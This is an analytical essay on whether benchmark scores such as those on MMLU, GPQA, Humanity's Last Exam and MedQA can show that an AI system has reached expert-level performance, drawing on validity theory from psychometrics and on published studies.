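# Whether benchmarks can show that AI has reached expert-level performance

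## What a benchmark score is and how it becomes a claim about expertise

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many of the best-known benchmarks are exams with questions in medicine, law, physics or history, and the score is the percentage that a system answers correctly. Companies and journalists often go further and call a system with a high score "expert-level", "human-level" or "superhuman". OpenAI claimed "human-level performance" on graduate exams for GPT-4, and Anthropic claimed "graduate-level reasoning" for Claude. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) cite both claims in *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief, and ask how a policymaker could check them. This question has some practical importance because the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models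 pose a systemic risk.

A benchmark score measures how well a system answered a particular set of questions. Expertise is an ability that must also extend to questions nobody has asked yet. Inferring that ability from the score takes several steps, and most disputes about "expert-level" AI are about one of them.

### A ten-question benchmark

Suppose a veterinary college writes a test of ten questions, called items, about horses. One item is "How many pairs of ribs does a horse usually have?", with the options 14, 16, 18 and 20. This item is closed-ended because it has one short answer, which a person or a computer can mark right or wrong without judgement. "Write a treatment plan for this mare" would be open-ended. The college also writes an answer key, which lists the answers it will count as correct, such as 18 for the question about ribs. If an AI system's answers match the key on eight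 of the ten items, its accuracy is 80%.

We can't tell whether 80% is a good score without something to compare it to. So the college gives the same ten items to five horse vets, who have an hour and no books, and they average 70%. That figure is a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark under stated conditions. Changing the group or the conditions can change the baseline. First-year students might get 40%, and the same five vets might get 95% with their textbooks open. The same AI system, with its score of 80%, would easily beat the students but lose to the vets with textbooks.

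Two years later, every leading system gets nine or ten items right. The benchmark has reached saturation, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the leading systems or measure further improvement. The college needs harder questions or a different kind of test, because a system can score this well without knowing everything about horses.

### How "expert-level" became a label

Within a year, the top models passed the human baseline on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018. Its harder successor, SuperGLUE, lasted about another year. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) took this as a sign that the tests were missing something, since the models were plainly still worse than people at understanding language as a whole. Their replacement, MMLU, has nearly 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics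 to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam.

MMLU also introduced a new human baseline. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, where blind guessing would score 25%. The paper's threshold for "expert-level accuracy", about 89.8%, was an estimate made without having a panel of experts sit the test. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score on each underlying exam (around 87% for the medical one) and made what they called an educated guess where they had no such data.

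GPT-3, the strongest model of its kind at the time, scored 43.9% on MMLU. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that a model named Chinchilla reached 67.6%, already above the 63.4% that forecasters had expected for June 2023. Leading models later passed 90%, and MMLU became saturated too.

Two harder exams followed. GPQA (2023) has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would be little help. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field got 65%, and GPT-4 got 39% on the hardest subset. Humanity's Last Exam (2025) has 2,500 questions from nearly a thousand contributors, who describe it with the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). GPT-4o got 2.7% on it, and GPT-5,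 which came out after the questions were public, got 25.3%. Models have since scored much higher.

For MMLU, "expert-level" described the score that strong human candidates would get, but in the title of the paper on Humanity's Last Exam it describes the questions. A question can take an expert to write, but a high score on a thousand such questions might be more than any expert could manage, or might come from something other than expertise. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025), which argues against giving AI systems human tests, traces a similar change in what people take benchmarks to measure. Early papers described a benchmark as a dataset for checking accuracy on a task. By 2024, the paper on MMLU-Pro, an updated MMLU, described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence", which the people who built those benchmarks had never claimed.

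### What validity means

Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before when testing people. A construct is an ability or trait that a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as medical competence. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the construct. In the classic paper on the subject, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that testers need this kind of validity whenever no available measure fully defines the quality they care about.

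Their example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Using the scores only to predict sweating requires no interpretation. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are other explanations to consider. Perhaps it measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The ambition explanation would then look much weaker. No single correlation settles what the test measures, and the case for the anxiety interpretation depends on how well the evidence rules out the alternatives.

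The main kinds of validity are easy to tell apart on the horse test:

- Content validity is the degree to which the items cover the subject. Ten questions about bones would leave out colic, lameness and foaling.
- Criterion validity is agreement with some measure that people already accept. The college could check whether vets with high scores also get high marks from senior colleagues who watch them examine horses.
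- Predictive validity is criterion validity with a time lag. Do students who score well this year lose fewer patients over the next two?
- Convergent validity means that the scores rise and fall with other tests of the same ability, say an oral exam in horse medicine.
- Discriminant validity means that the scores don't track tests of something else. If they followed reading speed as closely as they followed the oral exam, the college might really have written a reading test.

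Researchers sort these kinds of validity differently. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats all of them as aspects of construct validity, while *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Stanford brief, keeps content and criterion validity separate. The disagreement makes little difference. A more important principle comes from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidelines of the American associations for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME), which hold that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score for some purpose, never to the test itself. For example, the horse test may be good evidence that a student followed the lectures but poor evidence that she can run a practice.

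The same score can therefore support one claim but not another. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the system can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it has "human-expert-level mathematical reasoning", because that claim goes much further beyond what the test measured.

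### Four steps from a score to expertise

The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed a way of handling that distance. Cook and Hatala (2016) explain it for people who train doctors in *Validation of educational assessments*. Kane splits the use of any test into a series of inferences: from a performance to a mark, from marks to performance across the whole test domain, from there to real life, and from real life to a decision. Each inference rests on assumptions and needs its own evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply the idea to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They write it as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is the extra assumptions and I is the conclusion, and they note that very little follows from the scores without A. They also borrow Kane's comparison of the inferences to the spans of a bridge, where one failed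 span can cut off the conclusion even if the others are sound.

For a claim that an AI system is "expert-level", the bridge has four spans:

1. from the marked score to the share of items that the system truly solved;
2. from that share to "as good as experts on these items";
3. from these items to expert-level ability in the field;
4. from the field to doing experts' work, or to human-level intelligence.

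Step 1 needs evidence about the marking. If the answer key is wrong about the ribs, a system that gives the right answer loses a mark. Guessing can raise a score. A system that can answer six of ten four-option items and guesses blindly at the other four will score seven on average. Another problem is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in what a model was trained on or can look up during the test. Useful evidence includes specialists' rechecks of the key and developers' searches of the training data for the questions.

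Step 2 needs a human baseline on the same items, marked the same way, and enough items for a meaningful comparison. With ten items, the usual 95% margin around a score of 80% is roughly 25 points either way, so the system's lead over the five vets could easily be luck. On the 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam, the margin around GPT-5's 25.3% is 1.7 points. Many benchmarks lack a human baseline, despite the talk of "human-level" models. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 32.4% of the papers included a comparison with one.

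Step 3 requires content, convergent and discriminant validity. It also requires measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in two groups, so that their scores can be compared. A vet who can answer ten hard questions about horses has normally spent years around horses and can do a great deal else. An AI system that gives the same ten answers may not have those other abilities, so someone has to test for them.

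Support for claims based on a high GPQA score weakens quickly as the claims get broader. In the Stanford brief, Salaudeen and colleagues rated three claims that people might base on such a score. They judged it mostly sound to say that the system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted more evidence for the claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences, for instance from medicine or engineering and from open-ended questions. They found the claim of general reasoning ability largely unsupported. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, but the order seems hard to dispute.

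ImageNet, an older benchmark, tests whether a program can name what is in a photograph. When researchers rebuilt its test set in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a decent guide to which model is better but a poor guide to how well any model will do elsewhere. "Expert-level" is a claim about how good a system is, so a benchmark could rank every model correctly and still give no sound basis for using the label.

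Step 4 needs criterion and predictive evidence from the work itself. Cook and Hatala note that teachers who use medical simulators usually want to know how a trainee will do with patients rather than in the simulator. Such evidence has been limited for AI systems, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks. A claim of human-level intelligence instead needs results on many unrelated abilities and a reason to think those results can be combined into a single level.

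Views on whether benchmarks can show expert-level performance fall into three groups. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which introduces Humanity's Last Exam, holds that hard exams written by experts can show expert-level ability, but it limits this claim to closed-ended questions and says that a high score would not by itself suggest the ability to do research independently. Sühr and colleagues hold that a score on an exam made for people means little about an AI system until somebody has validated that interpretation for AI systems. Others hold that only performance on professional work counts. They would test whether a system can do a vet's job by giving it a vet's cases and having vets judge its work.

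## The case that hard exams written by experts can show expert-level ability

Medical boards and bar associations use exams to help decide who may practise. They can't watch a candidate treat every disease or argue every kind of case, so they ask a few hundred questions and infer from a good score that the candidate knows the rest of the subject well enough. People who trust hard exams for AI make the same inference. If the questions are difficult, cover a field broadly and are written by experts, a system that answers nearly all of them probably knows much of what those experts know.

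Exams are also practical. A computer can mark short answers, so an exam with thousands of questions costs little to run, and anyone can run it again on next year's systems. Asking vets to judge an AI system's treatment plans would take far longer, and two vets might disagree about the same plan. Short answers also make bluffing harder. Someone who knows little about birds might impress a tired examiner with a fluent essay, but good writing can't make up for a wrong count of the tendons on a bone.

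Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best support for this position. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, ran it with Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and testing.

### How the organisers chose the questions

In autumn 2024 the organisers invited experts around the world to write questions that the best AI models could not answer. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted for the exam could also become a co-author of the paper. The contributors came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, and most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

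*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes an exam in which each question needed a single answer that other specialists would accept and that a quick web search would not find. Contributors had to supply a detailed solution, along with their name and institution. The organisers refused open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of a tombstone inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Syrian script. About three-quarters of the questions require an exact short answer, and the rest are multiple choice with five or more options.

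The organisers then tested each draft on several leading models. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged authors to change the question, for instance by altering the number of options, to reduce the effect of luck. After more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions had passed.

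Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields graded these questions and suggested improvements, which left about 6,000 candidates. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers approved the final questions and kept some private to check for contamination. If a system does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably learned the public answers.

The first version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had 3,000 questions. The organisers later cut the public set to 2,700 and then, in April 2025, to 2,500. According to Scale AI's web page about the project, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers made the last cut by removing questions in which readers had correctly reported errors. They also looked for questions that a model got wrong on its own but right with a search engine. A person checked each one and removed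 any whose answer was easy to find online. Some replacements came from a reserve of good questions.

### What the organisers say a high score would show

The organisers' main claim for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is narrower than its name suggests. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* says that a high score would show "expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions" and knowledge of the latest science. The organisers don't think a high score alone would suggest independent research ability or artificial general intelligence, because HLE sets structured academic problems rather than open-ended research or creative problem-solving.

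Scale AI went further at the launch, describing HLE as a test of whether AI had reached "world-class expert-level reasoning and knowledge capabilities" in many subjects. It did not mention closed-ended questions in that sentence. Phan and colleagues called HLE the "final" closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind, but changed "final" to "expert-level" in the journal version a year later.

The claim worth defending is the narrow one, that a system with a high score is as good as experts on these questions and would be as good on other closed-ended academic questions of the same difficulty. This covers the second of the four steps from a score to expertise and part of the third. It does not cover whether the system can do experts' work. Knowing that the narrow claim holds for a system would still be useful, just as a person who could answer almost any factual question about horses would be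 worth consulting even if she had never handled one.

### Scores since 2024

In the table below, the HLE scores up to GPT-5 come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and the Claude Fable 5.2 score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran the three systems on HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version of the exam from the same two organisers.

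| System | Exam and conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HLE | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HLE | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | HLE | 4.6% |
| o1 | HLE | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE, after the questions were public | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | HLE, after the questions were public | 25.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | HLE, with tools | 74.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | HLE-Diamond, no tools | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HLE-Diamond, no tools | 64% |
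| Claude Opus 5.5 | HLE-Diamond, no tools | 68% |

These figures aren't directly comparable. "Tools" usually means web search and the ability to run code, so the 74.2% is more like the result of the horse vets with their textbooks open. HLE-Diamond has different questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, each system gets one attempt at each question, with no options to choose from, and another language model marks the answers.

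Artificial Analysis calls HLE-Diamond "refined" without giving the rule for choosing its thousand questions. Dropping faulty questions would tend to raise scores and dropping easy ones would lower them, so we can't tell whether 68% on HLE-Diamond is a better or worse result than 74.2% on the original. On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both get 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. Even the best systems are some way from a perfect score, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, gets 37%, so the new exam still separates models well.

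HLE's organisers also asked each model to rate its confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. If a model is well calibrated, half of the answers it rates at 50% are right. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 89 percentage points for GPT-4o, which gave high confidence ratings to nearly all its answers even though nearly all were wrong. For GPT-5 the gap was still 50 points. Specialists are often overconfident too, but a good one usually knows when a question is outside her field. Accuracy doesn't measure this part of expertise, so a claim of expert-level performance should probably come with both the accuracy score and the confidence gap.

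### Whether exam success goes with other achievements

HLE's questions have been public since early 2025, so newer models may have learned the answers. New questions are a good check on this. In April and May 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with known answers, mostly at a three-day workshop at a Max Planck institute in Leipzig. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Zibrowius (2026) reports that five leading models, given one attempt each, left 41 questions unsolved. Three of those models then had 20 attempts each, which left 16 unsolved. Two models that spend longer thinking solved all but two of the remaining questions.

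That is a very strong result on questions too new for the models to have trained on. But a question counted as solved if any model got it right on any attempt, which is more generous than an ordinary exam, where each candidate is scored separately. The first stage is the closest to exam conditions, but its 59 solved questions are also the combined total for five models.

Mathematics offers better evidence than exam scores alone, because AI systems have also produced new results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of another benchmark written by expert mathematicians, and notes that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the subject's most famous open problems.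 Open problems have no answer key to memorise, so these results support the view that high scores on hard mathematics exams have gone along with real mathematical ability. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE.

The argument is weaker for the rest of the exam. HLE's organisers avoided inferring research ability from a score, and the evidence of research ability in mathematics comes from the proofs. Extending the argument to chemistry or classics would call for similar evidence in those fields. Professional work is a separate question. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met the standard for an employee on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation.

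The comparison with licensing exams also has a weak point when it comes to easy questions. A medical board doesn't ask candidates to count coffee mugs, because anyone who can pass the rest of the exam can do that. To test whether the same is true of AI, Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 simple prompts in families of four closely related ones. One prompt shows a picture of mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

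The five best models got 96% to 98% of single prompts right. When a model had to succeed on all four prompts in a family, the average fell to 85.8%. Much of that drop is to be expected, since a model that misses 3% of prompts at random will miss at least one in about 11% of families. Still, people find these questions easy, and the same generation of models can do research mathematics. Most of the remaining errors (73%) involved seeing what was in a picture, which a mainly text exam would rarely reveal. An examiner of AI systems can therefore assume much less about the candidates than a licensing board can.

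### What happens when the organisers pick questions that models fail

The early HLE scores are less informative than they look, because the organisers had removed the questions that models could answer. The horse exam shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the veterinary college drafts 100 questions and tries them once on an AI system that always gets 60 of them right, never gets 30 right, and gets the other 10 right half the time. The system would average 65% on the full draft.

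The college now removes every question that the system answered correctly, including all 60 of the reliable ones and about five of the ten uncertain ones. When the system sits the published exam of 35 questions, it will get two or three right by luck, or about 7%, even though it knows as much about horses as it did before.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the paper on HLE, acknowledges this, describing the low scores as "partially by design". It attributes the few right answers to the same kind of inconsistency and warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Since 24% of the questions have five or more options, a system that guessed blindly at those and left the others blank would score up to 4.8% on average. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that, though they presumably knew more about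 academic subjects than a system guessing at random.

If more than 70,000 attempts led to about 13,000 surviving questions, roughly four in five attempts failed to stump the models. This doesn't mean the models would have scored 80% on an unfiltered exam, because many attempts may have been poor drafts or new versions of the same question. But the models of 2024 would surely have scored much more than 2.7% on an exam made from the contributors' first ideas. The organisers took the low scores as a sign of a marked gap between AI and human experts. There may well have been such a gap, but we can't tell how wide it was from a score of 2.7% on questions chosen because they stumped the models.

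The selection also makes later progress look faster. Suppose a new system learns to answer half of the 30 horse questions that the old one never got right, and is otherwise the same. Its score would rise from 65% to 80% on the college's full draft, but from 7% to 50% on the published exam. This effect presumably explains some of the rise from 2.7% to 74.2% on HLE, in addition to the help of tools.

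Removing the questions that models answered correctly makes the exam harder for later models, so this selection can't explain why one of them scores well. It can also keep questions with wrong answer keys in the exam, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since systematically checked and revised the exam.

### An expert made of a thousand people

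A high score on HLE raises a different problem, because no human expert could get one. The exam covers more than a hundred subjects, and its contributors mostly wrote questions about their own subjects. Suppose it had 100 subjects with 25 questions each, and a specialist could answer 90% of those in her own subject and 5% of the others. She would get about 146 of the 2,500 right, or 6%. That is less than the 8.0% o1 scored when the organisers were describing AI as far behind experts.

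These figures are invented, and a mathematician would do better because so much of the exam is mathematics. But someone who answered half of the mathematics questions correctly and no others would get only about 20%. HLE's standard is the combined knowledge of nearly a thousand people, which the organisers call the "expert human frontier".

"Expert-level performance" on HLE could therefore mean matching all the contributors combined or matching a typical specialist in each subject. A score of 74.2% is too low for the first standard, because the contributors together supplied an answer to every question. The second is closer to what people usually mean by an expert, but an overall percentage can't show whether a system meets it. Mathematics, physics, chemistry, computer science and engineering make up 71% of HLE, so a system could in principle reach 74% by correctly answering all of those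 questions and only about one in nine of the rest, which include all of biology, medicine and the humanities. Claude Fable 5.2 is unlikely to be so lopsided, but readers would need its scores by subject to know.

Scores by subject would only partly solve the problem, because each subject also combines many specialties. An ornithologist who studies migration may not know how many tendons that hummingbird bone supports, and the person who wrote the question may know just as little about migration. A system that correctly answered 58% of the knowledge questions in ornithology might know more of the answers than any ornithologist does, or it might be missing things that all of them would consider basic.

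A defender of the exam can reply that this breadth is itself an achievement. No human has ever been able to answer hard questions in a hundred subjects, so "expert-level" might even be too modest a description of a system that can. I think this reply is right about breadth, but a defender who makes it is no longer comparing the system with a human expert, and that comparison is what made the label meaningful.

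Licensing exams avoid the problem by setting a pass mark that a competent newcomer to the profession can reach. Even MMLU's threshold of 89.8%, though partly a guess, was based on how strong candidates do on real exams. HLE's organisers don't say what score counts as "high accuracy". To decide whether 74.2% is high enough, someone would have to test specialists on questions in their own subjects that other people wrote.

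## The case that exam scores need separate validation before they say anything about AI

Even if an AI system matched specialists' scores on a fair exam in their own subjects, measurement theorists, who study how tests work, would still ask whether the two scores meant the same thing. An employer can infer a lot about a chemist from a good exam result because generations of chemists have sat exams and then gone to work, where others could see how well they did. AI systems have no such record, and they may have reached their scores in a very different way.

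### An instrument made for people

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare giving human tests to AI with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead. They regard exams, intelligence tests and personality questionnaires as the same kind of instrument. Test developers write items for a particular group of people, try them on a sample of that group and keep the items that behave as their theory predicts. The scores then have a known meaning for that group, but not necessarily for other people. A university entrance exam, for example, would be unsuitable for assessing small children.

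The usual way to describe how an item works is with a simple equation:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

- Xᵢ is the test-taker's score on item i.
- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the test-taker's level of the trait, which nobody can observe directly.
- λᵢ, the factor loading, is how much the score on the item rises with each extra unit of the trait.
- αᵢ is the score to expect from a test-taker whose trait level is zero.
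- εᵢ is everything else that affects the answer, such as luck or a misread word.

Suppose the veterinary college sets a longer exam with 100 five-option items, 50 about facts and 50 about cases. The trait ξ is skill in horse medicine, on a scale from 0 to 10. For people, every item has α = 0.2, because a blind guess is right one time in five, and λ = 0.06. A vet with a skill of 8 therefore answers any given item correctly with probability 0.2 + 0.06 × 8 = 0.68. On average she gets 34 fact items and 34 case items right, for a total of 68.

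An AI system that has read every horse textbook takes the exam. It gets 92% of the fact items right regardless of its skill, so for those items α = 0.92 and λ = 0. The case items work as they do for people, but the system's skill is only 4, so it has a 0.44 chance of getting each one right. It answers 46 fact items and 22 case items correctly, and its total is also 68.

Anyone who interpreted the system's 68 as they would a vet's would put its skill at 8, when it is really 4. Despite their equal totals, the vet and the system would also score differently on new questions. On 50 new cases, the vet would get about 34 right and the system 22. On 50 new facts, the vet would again get 34 and the system 46.

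Measurement invariance, the property that would make the two totals comparable, has a formal definition that Sühr and colleagues take from the psychometrician William Meredith:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), for every trait level y and every group g

F is the probability distribution of the answers, and the vertical bar means "given". The equation means that once we know a test-taker's level of the trait, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answers. The horse exam fails this condition because a person with a skill of 4 would get 44% of the fact items right, while the system gets 92%. Such a failure can also understate an AI system's skill. A system that understood horses well but couldn't read the X-rays in the exam would score lower than an equally skilled vet.

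To check for invariance, researchers estimate each item's α and λ separately for the two groups and compare them. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality questionnaire item about being inventive, which should reflect open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so that trait explained about 36% of the variation in their answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. They also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

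This demonstrates the method clearly but is weak evidence about exams, because a personality item has no right answer and 100 runs of one model from 2023 mostly show how random that model is. Other failures on personality tests are weak evidence about exams too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes models that agreed with both a statement and its opposite, which is a serious problem for a questionnaire but could hardly happen in the same way on a chemistry exam.

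The evidence from tests with right answers is more mixed. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to try out new exam questions on language models instead of people. Roughly the same items are often hard for both, but the match varies widely between subjects and tests. Ten models made the 1,031 items of a Brazilian national exam look systematically easier than they are for people. That alone could simply reflect the models' greater knowledge of the material. A difference in which items are hardest is more worrying, because it suggests that some items are easy for models for reasons unrelated to what the exam is supposed to measure.

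Invariance can also fail between two AI systems. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that got 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right would score 84% on the two subjects combined, while a model with the reverse results would score 56%. Sühr and colleagues note that there is no reason to treat law as a better indicator of general intelligence than chemistry, and that further training on legal questions would raise a model's total without making it more intelligent.

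Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a standard way to carry out the invariance check they ask for. The check needs a representative sample of each group, and nobody knows what a representative sample of AI systems would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of the same few. Researchers also haven't agreed on whether one model is like a person or like a whole population.

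### Why a licensing exam can be so short

Professional exams depend heavily on the link between what they test and what they leave out. A medical licensing exam doesn't test whether candidates can calm a frightened patient or notice that a colleague has misread a chart. Examiners can leave these skills out because a candidate who knows the right drug for a rare infection has normally also been through medical school and spent years with patients. The knowledge is worth testing in its own right, but testing it is also a quick way to gauge skills that would take weeks to observe.

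A doctor who can name the right drug on an exam tends to have other clinical skills too, because people learn both while becoming doctors. An AI system can learn the drug from a textbook without meeting a patient, so its correct answer may be a much weaker sign of those other skills. It may also be a good sign, since medical writing contains a great deal about patients and mistakes. Researchers need to test AI systems on those skills directly to find out.

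The designers of the United States Medical Licensing Examination have refined it over decades by observing how people perform, and researchers have studied how doctors' scores relate to their later careers. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) see no compelling reason to assume that the exam is equally valid for language models. Yet in their review of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years, 60% of the studies had tested models on public benchmarks built from medical exams.

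They then tried to validate one of these benchmarks, MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the licensing exam. For each question, they found ten real patients at a large academic hospital whose doctors had written the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, in their plan. A model that really had the medical knowledge should have been able to use it on those patients. The last column of the table shows how often a model was right about the matched patients when it had answered the exam question correctly.

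| Model | MedQA | Patient cases | Patient cases after a correct MedQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Across all seven models, exam accuracy had almost no relation to accuracy on patient cases. Llama 3 had the second-lowest exam score but did best with the patients. If the exam predicted performance perfectly, the last column would be close to 100%. For GPT-4, a correct exam answer raised the chance of being right about a matching patient only from 28% to 29%. For the other models, the increase was between 3 and 14 points.

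Alaa and colleagues suggest some reasons why MedQA scores may not reflect how well a model would do in clinical practice. MedQA gives a list of possible answers, which real patients do not, and the models did worse as the number of options increased. Its case descriptions contain only what a candidate needs, whereas hospital notes are full of irrelevant detail. It also has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment.

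The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence against exams. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the hospital notes, so its low score may partly reflect a tendency to decline rather than a lack of knowledge. Two patients who need the same drug can be very different cases, and Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that there may be better ways to match patients. They report no results for doctors. A doctor's correct answer on MedQA might also be a poor guide to her accuracy on ten sets of messy notes, in which case the exam would be no worse a test of models than of people. The sample of seven models is small, and all of them are now old. The experiment does show that researchers can check an exam against real cases, and that the result can be bad enough to change how people should read a leaderboard.

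Validation can also succeed. In mathematics, high exam scores have been accompanied by proofs of open problems, which is the kind of outside evidence measurement theorists ask for. But that evidence applies only to mathematics and can't validate scores on a medical exam.

### Reading a score as a sample

All of this assumes that a test score stands for a hidden trait, but a score can also be read as a sample of the behaviour it is meant to predict. A horse owner who needs a farrier could test applicants' spatial reasoning, on the theory that people who reason well about shapes will fit shoes well, or she could ask each applicant to shoe a horse. Psychologists call the first kind of test a sign and the second a sample. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) credit the distinction to Goodenough, and Wernimont and Campbell made it well known in personnel selection in 1968. *Predicting Performance in Higher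 Education Using Proximal Predictors* reports that they argued that samples of behaviour predict later behaviour better than signs do.

Research on university admissions shows that a test that samples the later work can predict performance well even when nobody knows which trait it measures. *Admission testing for higher education* (Niessen, Meijer and Tendeiro, 2018) covers three years of applicants to a psychology degree in the Netherlands, more than 2,300 people. The applicants read two chapters of a first-year textbook and sat an exam like those they would take as students. In most comparisons, their exam scores predicted their university grades about as well as their school grades did. In the first year's group, exam scores had a correlation of 0.49 with first-year university grades.

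The researchers also gave a sample of psychology students tests of cognitive ability and questionnaires about their study habits, expecting these to explain the exam scores. To their surprise, cognitive ability was unrelated to the scores. So the exam was useful for predicting grades even though its designers couldn't say which mental ability it measured. *A trial studying approach to predict college achievement* (Meijer and Niessen, 2015) had already answered the complaint that such a test lacks construct validity: "when you can reliably sample the criterion behaviour, we do not need traits".

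A defender of AI benchmarks can likewise treat a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam as a record of how often a system answered hard academic questions correctly, without inferring anything about a trait called knowledge or intelligence. If a group of chemists answers 60% of the same questions, the system did better on those questions. This comparison doesn't require invariance, because nobody has claimed that the two scores come from the same ability. That is enough for many purposes, such as getting short factual questions answered, where it doesn't matter whether the system and the chemists reach their answers in the same way.

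This is a good reply, and it supports the second of the four steps between a score and expertise, which is the claim that a system is as good as experts on these items. A fair comparison still requires a correct answer key and the same conditions for the system and the experts, but not a theory of the mind.

The reply also covers some of the third step, from these items to the wider field. A sample supports conclusions about the population it came from, as an opinion poll does. In the horse exam, we would expect the vet and the AI system to both score 68 again on a new exam that was also half facts and half cases. If the college changed the mix to 20 facts and 80 cases, the vet would still get 68, but the system would drop to about 54. So anyone who relies on the sample reading has to say which questions the exam is a sample of.

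For most AI benchmarks, it is hard to show that the questions represent the field they are meant to test. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam came from volunteers, who wrote about whatever they liked, and the organisers kept those that 2024 models got wrong. The questions are therefore not a random sample of the hard questions in chemistry or classics, although choosing them this way may be a good way to make an exam difficult.

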